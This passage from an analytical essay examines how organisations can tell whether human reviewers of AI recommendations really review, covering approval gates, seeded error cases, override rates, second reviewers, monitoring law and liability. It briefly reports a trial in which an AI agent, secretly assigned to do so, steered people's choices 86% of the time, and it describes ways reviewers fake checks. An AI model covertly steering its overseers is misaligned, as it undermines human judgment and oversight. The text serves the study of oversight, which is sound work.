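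Both results depend on how common real reviews are. If only one review in ten is real, a review that passes the check has a 51% chance of being real before reviewers adapt, and a 12% chance afterwards. The check is therefore least reassuring in the departments where rubber-stamping is most common, and an organisation that doesn't know how many of its reviews are real can't calculate these chances.

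These figures are for a check applied after signing. A gate changes the result because it sends failures back until they pass. When the gate rejects a careless reviewer's signature, the reviewer opens the missing attachment, waits and signs again. Eventually all 1,000 approvals pass, half of them still careless, and a pass no longer helps distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. The organisation should therefore keep the rejected attempts, which hold the useful evidence. It should also interpret them carefully, since Okafor's first attempt failed only because the claims department had replaced the specialist's letter.

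### When the measure becomes a target

The fall from 90% to 54% is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Before the check exists, reviewers spend time and open files because they are reading, so both measures rise and fall with how much they read. Once a signature depends on these measures, a reviewer can meet them without reading, which is usually quicker.

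Reviewers can pass these checks without a real review by letting the deliberation window run while they do something else, or by opening each file and closing it unread. Some will use software that opens the files for them. A reviewer with an impossible workload may see nothing wrong with this, because they can't honestly meet the requirements and still finish the day's cases.

The clearest documented case of staff faking activity comes from ordinary office monitoring. In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth- and investment-management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes regulatory filings in which the bank gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Gadgets that make a computer look busy became popular when people began working from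 home during the pandemic, and InvestmentNews reports that Amazon sells them for less than $20.

The case shows that well-paid staff in a closely regulated industry were willing to risk their jobs to fake a crude activity signal. Nobody has suggested that these employees were approving automated decisions, and the filings do not show how they spent their time. A reviewer who clicks through attachments takes a smaller risk than they did, because opening a file and learning nothing from it is not obviously misconduct.

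An organisation can respond by measuring more, such as scrolling, mouse movements or the time spent on each page. Each new signal works until reviewers know about it and can easily imitate it. Adding signals helps somewhat because it makes imitation more laborious, but it also means honest reviewers are watched more closely and may start to read in whatever way looks right in the log.

### Reading less over time

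A pass can also lose its value if reviewers gradually read less, even when no one fakes anything. The best evidence on this comes from open-source software. AI coding agents now submit changes to projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and human reviewers approve the changes, ask for revisions or only comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews written over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes.

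Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first tenth of reviewers' experience and the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Over the same span, the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the average number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

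Simple explanations don't fit well. The changes did not get smaller, and in the same projects the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. However, that comparison uses monthly totals, and too few reviewers had enough data in both periods for Yu and colleagues to compare the same individuals.

The most important finding for a deliberation window is that the median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. A twelve-hour minimum would have blocked the typical early review and accepted the typical late one, although the late reviews contained fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think that changes waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. This is an inference, because nobody measured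 inspection time, but it shows how misleading clock time could be as a sign of care.

It is less certain that reviewers became careless. The study did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the year. If their code improved, approving more of it was the right response. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would have approved more and inspected just as closely, whereas those whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so those who find fewer faults will approve more and write less. Some of this pattern would therefore appear even if their trust was justified. Habituation like that seen with warning dialogs is a plausible explanation, but the figures don't rule out a justified change of mind. Even at the end, most reviews did not result in an approval.

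In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer AI agents' requests for permission, then surveyed 115 more. How closely people looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and what could go wrong. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agents' actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agents were supposed to do.

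A fixed check is poorly suited to detecting this kind of decline. A reviewer who reads for ten minutes in January and one minute in July can pass it both times by opening the same files and waiting out the same window. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-examining long unbroken runs of approvals, which at least respond to a change in the reviewer's behaviour.

### The case for the checks

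Defenders of the two controls can accept nearly all of this, because their case never depended on the log proving that someone exercised judgment. Hygiene inspections are useful even though a restaurant kitchen can pass one and still serve bad food. Likewise, the two controls set a minimum standard for review, and some workplaces have fallen far below it.

In the Cigna case, a check that required reviewers to open the file would, on its first day, have blocked thousands of the batch denials that ProPublica described. Managers would have seen a failure that large in the company's own system, without detailed statistics. A clever reviewer might defeat such a check, but nobody has a perfect test, and dismissing this one would leave the crudest neglect in place.

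The checks also make neglect more time-consuming. A careless reviewer who could ignore a case in a second without a gate now has to return after the wait and open every required file, and some will decide that they may as well read. How many do so should depend on how much time faking still saves. If properly checking a mismatched billing code takes a minute and opening the file takes half of that, skipping the reading saves only thirty seconds. Flicking through the 1,180-page board pack saves more than 38 hours. This argument for the checks is therefore strong for short files and weak for long ones, where careful reading is most likely to matter.

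Activity records also affect blame. A doctor who signs a batch of unread denials can say that the company never asked for more, but one who clicks through fifty files to appear to have read them has done something deliberate, and the log is evidence of it. In the Wells Fargo filings, the stated reason for dismissal is simulated activity, not idleness. Many people who would cut corners would hesitate to fake a record, especially if a court might see it, and an organisation can use that reluctance by telling reviewers plainly what they are asserting when they sign.

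Gaming also does not always spread as far as the invented figures assume. Suppose the check persuades 200 of the 500 careless reviewers to examine their cases properly, and the other 300 learn to pass 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 approvals, 665 real reviews and 240 careless ones now pass. An approval that passes has about a 73% chance of being a real review, which is still weaker evidence than the original 90%. But reviewers have properly examined 200 more cases, which matters far more to the people who made those claims than how well the log classifies approvals.

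This defence is convincing if three conditions hold. Reviewers need enough hours to do the work honestly, or they will learn to approve cases without reviewing them. The required files have to be short enough to read and complete enough to reveal a mistake. Somebody who wants to know about failures has to look at them. A company in Cigna's position has little reason to install such a gate or act on what it shows, though a regulator or a court order could give it one.

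The floor's value also depends on how the organisation uses a pass. If the insurer treats a pass as the absence of one warning sign, the floor is useful and has few drawbacks. If the insurer presents a pass to claimants as proof of a careful review, or cuts other checks because the gate is in place, it is treating the pass as stronger evidence than it is. The temptation to do this is considerable, since a log of thousands of passes is easy to produce and looks impressive in a lawsuit.

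If careless reviewers adapt to the check without reading more, 875 of the 1,000 approvals pass. If the check turns 200 careless reviews into real ones, 905 pass. But an insurer that sees 905 in its log can't tell whether its reviewers are reading more or have become slightly better at passing the check without reading, unless it also finds out how many mistakes they catch.

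## Checks that test the reviewer's judgment

The most direct way for an organisation to learn how many mistakes its reviewers catch is to put cases with known errors in their queues. These are called seeded cases.

### Seeded cases

An insurer could make a test case from a closed claim whose correct outcome several experts agree on. It would invent a new claimant and alter the software's summary to contradict the evidence, as in the earlier example of the injury on page 12 of the scan report. A flag that only the gate can read marks the case as a test. If Okafor approves the refusal, the gate records a miss, stops the letter and shows Okafor page 12. If Okafor rejects the refusal and cites the injury, the gate records a catch.

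A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Ghanem therefore asks for matching cases without an error, so that the organisation can also count wrongful rejections.

The ICO's guidance lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, among its options for checking that human review is meaningful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "habituation testing", in which reviewers of an AI agent's work periodically receive materially wrong proposals, which software blocks before they can take effect.

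Airports already run such tests at scale. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the screener spots it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before screening bags again.

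The test may also improve the work it measures. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. About half of the 102 students also saw 50 extra displays, all containing a T, mixed in with 250 ordinary ones. Those students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no measurable rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggests that they did better because targets seemed more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the gain.

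The extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If an insurer adds ten cases with seeded errors to 500 real cases, ten of which contain errors, the share of cases with errors rises only from 2% to about 4%, so the insurer should probably expect a smaller benefit. Becker and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which is one more reason to expect little from a timer alone.

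### What planted errors have revealed

The mammogram experiment that the EDPS describes was in effect a seeded test. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told radiologists that a new AI product had graded the images, but the researchers had chosen the grades. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

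| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The product was also wrong in 30% of those 40 cases, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The comparison is still strong, because the same radiologists read both kinds of image.

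Newer studies have mostly found the same. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had overlooked the cancer. They also looked at those images less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations. Reading time would have been a poor measure of this loss of scrutiny because it also varied with the number of AI prompts, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

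Experience may protect some people from following a wrong suggestion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But each group made only 30 readings of these scans with the AI and 30 without it, and in the mammogram experiment even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. For these reasons, an organisation should test its senior reviewers too.

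### What ten cases can show

Suppose each reviewer receives ten seeded cases, all equally hard. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *p*, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible score.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Five or fewer caught | Seven or fewer caught | All ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 7% | 35% |
| 80% | 3% | 32% | 11% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% | 0.1% |

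A reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors would very rarely catch five or fewer out of ten, but one who normally catches half often would. Ten cases are much less useful for telling a good reviewer from a fairly good one. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

The pass mark matters when an organisation tests many people. If 200 reviewers each catch 90% of errors on average, and the organisation investigates everyone who scores seven or fewer out of ten, it will investigate about 14 of them because of chance alone. Seeded cases are therefore safer for judging a department than a person. Ten reviewers with ten cases each supply 100 results, enough to show whether the department catches most errors or only half.

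If a reviewer handles 24 cases a day at fifteen minutes each, seeding one case in fifty would provide ten seeded cases in about 21 working days and take up two and a half hours of the reviewer's time. Writing convincing cases takes more effort, because it requires people who know the work well and the organisation needs a steady supply.

### When the test looks like a test

Reviewers can do well on seeded cases without reviewing properly if they can recognise the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of their own airport's projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the weapon was projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it was projected onto a bag. A claims reviewer could learn to look for similar signs, such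 as a claimant with no history or a summary edited after the rest of the file was complete.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends seeded tests. It also warns that they plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real problems, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

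Even realistic planted errors can train reviewers to look for the wrong mistakes. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked people to look for either of two letters and found that detection of each letter improved according to how often it appeared in the extra displays. If every seeded claim lists the wrong knee, reviewers will get better at checking knees but may not get better at catching other errors. The insurer should take its planted errors from mistakes that audits and complaints have uncovered, and keep changing them.

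Ghanem measures the gap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. If audits show that reviewers miss 40% of the system's real errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and the test overstates how well they catch real errors. A ratio near 1 would justify more confidence in the test.

### Judgment before advice

An organisation can test a reviewer's judgment on every case, not just on occasional seeded ones, by recording it before showing the recommendation. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that does this for documents such as grant proposals and tenders. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows it next to the AI's and highlights the differences. For each criterion, the tool gives the AI's justification with excerpts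 from the document and links to the relevant policy clause. Reviewers can flag reasoning they think is wrong, and the tool logs these flags.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated DOCUEVAL on a single research paper and reported no test with human reviewers. The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's recommendation comes from experiments such as the one on predicting students' results, where people did much better if they had not seen the AI's wrong answer. An approval gate could enforce that order by encrypting the recommendation and releasing the key only after the reviewer has signed a judgment.

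Ghanem's measures of oversight include the share of cases in which the reviewer's own judgment differs from the software's. Suppose the software is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, the reviewer working alone is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they should disagree about 140 times, with the reviewer wrong in about 95 of those cases and the software wrong in about 45. If the log shows only ten disagreements, the reviewer probably either learned the recommendation beforehand or makes the same mistakes as the software.

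The software is right in about two-thirds of disagreements, so a reviewer has good reason to reconsider after one. But a reviewer who always defers to the software lets through all 50 of its errors, including the 45 the reviewer had caught. The gate should record both the first judgment and the final one, and a third person could settle any differences between them.

Reviewers can game this check by entering the usual answer. If the software recommends refusal in 97% of cases, someone who always writes "refuse" without opening a file will disagree with it only 3% of the time. The method is also slow, since the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help from the AI. DOCUEVAL's excerpts make the AI's reasoning quicker to verify, but the reviewer sees them only after finishing an evaluation. For work the AI produced, such as a change to a program, the reviewer can only write down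 beforehand what a good answer must contain.

### Reasons and questions

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain a decision only when they disagree with the software. The ICO, for example, wants a log of overrides "including the reasons why". Such a log helps improve the system, but if an override takes a paragraph and an approval takes one click, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. Requiring a written reason for both removes this difference in effort.

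The reviewer's reason for agreeing should be easy to check. "I have reviewed the file and agree" isn't, because it would fit any case. It is better to have the reviewer cite the page that counts most heavily against the recommendation and explain why it doesn't change the result. An auditor can then open that page and see whether the explanation makes sense.

A comprehension question is more direct. Before signing, Okafor might have to state what the scan report found in the left knee. This resembles the warning dialogs that made people retype the important line, and those dialogs kept working after many repetitions. But the question has to concern something relevant to the decision, or the reviewer will search the file for the answer. If software writes the questions, they will tend to cover facts the software detected, whereas the reviewer is there to find the ones it missed.

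Generative AI weakens both checks. A reviewer can paste the file into a chatbot and ask for two sentences supporting the refusal, or for the answer about the knee. Copied reasons used to be easy to find because the same sentence appeared in hundreds of files, but a chatbot can word each one differently and cite a real page. If the chatbot relies on the same mistaken summary as the recommendation, the written reason will repeat the error more convincingly.

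A short conversation is harder to fake. A supervisor could pick a few cases at random each month and ask the reviewer to explain them, with access to the evidence but not to a chatbot. Reviewers who handle hundreds of similar files may forget the details of even those they reviewed carefully, so the conversation should take place soon after the approval.

Written reasons for 24 cases a day take 48 minutes at two minutes each. If the reviewer with 120 cases a day and six hours to review them had to write reasons for every case, the writing would take four hours and leave one minute per case for reading.

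### Override rates

Override rates are very easy to collect, but interpreting them requires knowing the system's error rate. The organisation can estimate this by having experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations.

Suppose the experts find ten wrong recommendations in a sample of 200, an error rate of 5%. Over the next month, reviewers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, or 2%. Those 1,000 should contain about 50 errors, so the reviewers caught at most 20 of them, or 40%. If eight of the 20 overrides turn out to be mistaken, the reviewers caught only 12 errors, or 24%. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

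Ten errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate between about 2.4% and 9%, so the maximum share of errors caught could be anywhere from 83% down to 22%. The insurer would need a larger sample before accusing anyone of rubber-stamping.

An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove good work either. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who approve all 50 and reject 50 correct ones still have an override rate of 5%. If managers set a target override rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting a few borderline cases each week.

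Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair over a long enough period. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those without rejecting any correct ones, the chance of no overrides is about 70% over 20 cases and below 3% over 200.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the chances that the first and second reviewers miss the error in a particular case. Averaged over all cases with an error,

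chance that both miss = average of *m*₁ × average of *m*₂ + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when cases that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem applies the same formula, which comes from research on software failures, to an AI that writes code and a reviewer that checks it.

Suppose 80% of errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of those. The other 20% are hard, and each reviewer misses 80% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, but about 13% get past both, more than three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer catches only about a third of the errors that the first missed.

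The benefit shrinks further if both people see the same wrong recommendation. Inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were correct about 20% of the time when the recommendation was wrong. Two such readers would both be wrong on roughly 64% of those images, even if their mistakes were otherwise independent.

Reviewers may also rely on each other, with the first signing quickly because a colleague will check and the second signing because a colleague already has. To limit this, neither should see the other's decision, and at least one should judge the evidence before seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI Act's rule that two people "separately" verify a biometric match addresses part of the problem, but both can follow the rule and still be wrong if they trust the same match score.

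The evidence on double checking is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not, and they note that the practice may be too expensive. It roughly doubles the labour. A less labour-intensive arrangement sends only a random sample and the highest-stakes cases to a second reviewer, without telling the first which ones.

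Adding a second, different AI model helps, but an organisation cannot assume that it will supply the missing independence. Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints on programs written by AI. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five versions brought less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

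### Combining the checks with a gate

Two proposals from 2026 combine several of these measures with review time. Hsu and colleagues sort AI agents in banks into tiers by how much they do on their own. In one tier, a person approves every material action. To place an agent there, a bank would show how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, how good a sample of the reviews was, and how many injected errors reviewers caught. If the logs show that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, even if its settings require a person's approval. The proposal is a working draft, and the result depends heavily on who examines the logs, because a bank that wants the less autonomous tier has little reason to find its own reviewers inattentive.

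Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how people supervise the agents that do their research. For decisions that only a person may authorise, companies would report the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override. The report cites a trial published by Anthropic in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. For problems that automated monitors flag, companies would also report the time until a person has reviewed and fixed them.

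Hsu and colleagues worry about approvals that come too fast, while Pistillo and colleagues worry about reviews that come too late, because an agent can keep doing damage while it waits for review. A single target for review time would be a mistake, because the same number of minutes can mean careful reading in one setting and an overloaded team in another.

Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who work behind AI companies' monitors, although outside testers have planted failures to see what the monitors miss. Cost is one likely reason. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check whether an organisation meets rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training and that a stop button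 exists, or researchers can test whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Checklists are cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Tests require specialists, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change.

Langer and colleagues suggest using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. A test also needs an agreed right answer, and they point out that there often isn't one when the question is whether a decision was fair. Seeded cases work well for testing whether a reviewer catches a misread scan, but poorly for testing how a reviewer judges whether a family deserves an exception.

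A deliberation window and an access log are checklist items because an auditor can confirm that both exist without learning what reviewers notice. They work best alongside seeded cases, since each makes the other more informative. For example, the log can distinguish between two misses that would otherwise look the same. If Okafor misses the injury on page 12 and the log shows that nobody opened the scan report, the likely problem is neglect or workload. If Okafor had the page open for four minutes and still missed the injury, the insurer should look at training, the misleading summary, or how hard the finding is to spot in the report.

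A gate can also have reviewers record their own judgment first, by withholding the recommendation during the window, but the extra work limits this check to decisions with serious consequences. An organisation can track the override rate with any gate, provided it pays experts to review regular samples of cases for comparison. It is worth adding second reviewers for a random share of cases if they work blind. It is also worth requiring written reasons for high-stakes decisions, as long as someone reads a sample and talks to the people who signed them.

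## Measures that hold the organisation to account

The records an approval gate produces describe the reviewer and can protect a careful one. If a claimant accuses Okafor of ignoring a medical opinion, the log can show that the insurer added the opinion to the file only after Okafor had signed.

The same log can also help the insurer shift the blame. If Okafor misses the injury on page 12, the insurer has a record of Okafor's part in the mistake. It probably has no comparable record of how many other cases were waiting, who approved the format of the misleading summary, or why the company bought software that makes such mistakes.

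### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology but harms the operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. News reports blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for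 weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation, because that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed in this way, and some operators do neglect their work. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. Investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure she watched the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

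*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a chatbot recommends a drug that could harm the patient and the blame falls on the nurse who failed to catch it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day, or one about every 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift, and treats those approvals as evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly. The organisation remains accountable under the GDPR whatever the reviewer signs, although no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the agent's human reviewer.

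A fairer log would also cover the employer's side. With each approval, the gate can store the queue length, any request for more time or a missing document, and the manager's answer. Reviewers should be able to keep a copy, since they may need it after leaving the company.

### Monitoring the reviewers

A more detailed log means closer surveillance of staff, which data protection law limits. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. The measures that CNIL's *Employee monitoring* lists as illegal include one that flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Others recorded when a scanner had been idle for between one and ten minutes, or for ten minutes or more.

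Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* explains that Amazon tracked very fast scanning because it suggests that a worker has skipped a step, which can cause a stock error or a safety risk. The CNIL accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in preventing errors, but held that constant monitoring revealed too much about each worker's behaviour. A gate that flagged Cigna's doctors for signing denials every 1.2 seconds would work in much the same way as Amazon's measure, by treating speed as a sign of a skipped step.

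In December 2025 France's highest administrative court partly overturned the decision, cutting the fine to €15 million and finding some of the real-time tools lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The case therefore doesn't establish that an employer may never time individual actions. An insurer would have a stronger argument than a warehouse, because its log protects claimants as well as the company. It would still have to collect no more than it needs, tell reviewers what it collects, and use the data only for the purpose it gave them.

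The gate could log the time of delivery, the opening of each required document and the signature, but not mouse movements or webcam footage. The CNIL thought real-time data and weekly totals would have been enough for Amazon's managers. An insurer could likewise give managers weekly team figures and let auditors open an individual record when someone disputes a decision. It could delete the details once the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed. If the hash chain links only digests of the records' contents, deleting the contents does not break it.

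### Justifying the system before using it

Some critics think the organisation should stop relying on the reviewer as its main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that a human must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

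Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overrule software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they often do so to detain people it recommended releasing, and they are harsher when the defendant is Black. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The job is also difficult because an agency usually adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

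Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives because they had chosen to use the system.

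Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm before using it. In a written report, the agency would have to explain whether the use violates basic rights, which no amount of accuracy could excuse, how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and how well the algorithm has performed in open tests, given what is at stake. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show by experiment that they can, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

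The word "cannot" is too strong for the evidence. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He says that how far review can be improved is an open empirical question, and he names some promising methods, such as having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

The EDPS argues for improving individual review. Following a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, it lists what an effective overseer needs: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. In many of the failures that critics cite, overseers lacked at least one of these. Employment advisers in Poland could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers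 forbade overrides. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what advisers would do with more time and support.

Other evidence supports Green. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. More reading time would not obviously have changed that.

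Moving the decision higher up can also reproduce the original problem, since a council that receives a 300-page technical report the night before a vote may rubber-stamp it, much as an overloaded board might. Its approval can then go out of date. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* gives the example of a company that adopts a tool to summarise documents and later uses it to rank them, while the paperwork still refers to the original purpose. The remedy is to reopen the approval when the software, its supplier or its use changes significantly.

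Green also objects that good human review would make an unjust system harder to oppose. He may be right, but people whom the system wrongly refuses still need a competent reviewer, even if the agency should never have bought the system. The most useful part of his proposal is that an organisation should test whether its reviewers catch mistakes before relying on them, which is compatible with improving review. Private insurers have no city council to approve their plans, so a regulator would have to do so.

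### Personal liability and certification

American company law offers a precedent for making senior people sign. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. For every annual and quarterly report, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly makes a false certification faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if it was wilful.

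An insurer's chief medical officer could certify each quarter that reviewers had enough time for their cases and that the company had tested how many errors those reviewers caught. The person certifying would then be someone who can hire more staff, which Okafor cannot do.

Such a certificate can become a rubber stamp too. Many chief executives ask their subordinates to sign supporting certificates, which can shift blame onto them. Prosecutors must also prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud.

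Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that frontier AI companies name a person for every consequential decision and make a record before anyone acts on it. They distinguish answerability, which such a record provides, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. They would also judge the decision by what the person knew and did, because punishing bad outcomes has side effects. For example, a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a reviewer who had to answer personally for every claim paid by mistake would refuse the doubtful ones.

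Penalties do change how much effort is worthwhile. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a reviewer accepts the software's answer without working on the case if

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

where *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the software and the reviewer are right, λ is the cost of the reviewer's effort, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reviewer would be right 95% of the time and the software 90%. If the effort costs 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the threshold is 85%, so it pays to defer to the less accurate software. If they add up to 40, the threshold rises to 92.5% and it pays to do the work.

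Careful review becomes harder to motivate as software improves. Suppose it takes a reviewer $5 worth of effort and catches half the errors. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a penalty of $100 for each missed error is just enough to justify the effort (0.1 × 0.5 × $100 = $5). At an error rate of 1% the penalty must be $1,000, and at 0.1% it must be $10,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses the general problem that, under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive rises rapidly as the AI gets better. Seeded cases help because they add to the errors a reviewer can catch.

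### A model of penalties on companies

The company that supplies the reviewers can bear the penalty instead. A client who pays for AI-assisted work with human oversight can't see whether the reviewers could still catch a mistake. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that procedural records, such as who had training, are a poor guide to this. In Bauer's model, the credible sign is a large enough contractual pledge to pay if the work fails.

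The pledge has to exceed the client's loss because the client cannot always prove a failure. If the work is worth $100,000 and the client can prove only half the failures, the pledge must be at least $200,000 for the client to recover the full loss on average. It must also be within the provider's means, and no larger than a court will enforce. Since a 2015 ruling by the UK Supreme Court, English courts enforce such a clause unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer makes three main assumptions about how this would apply to human oversight:

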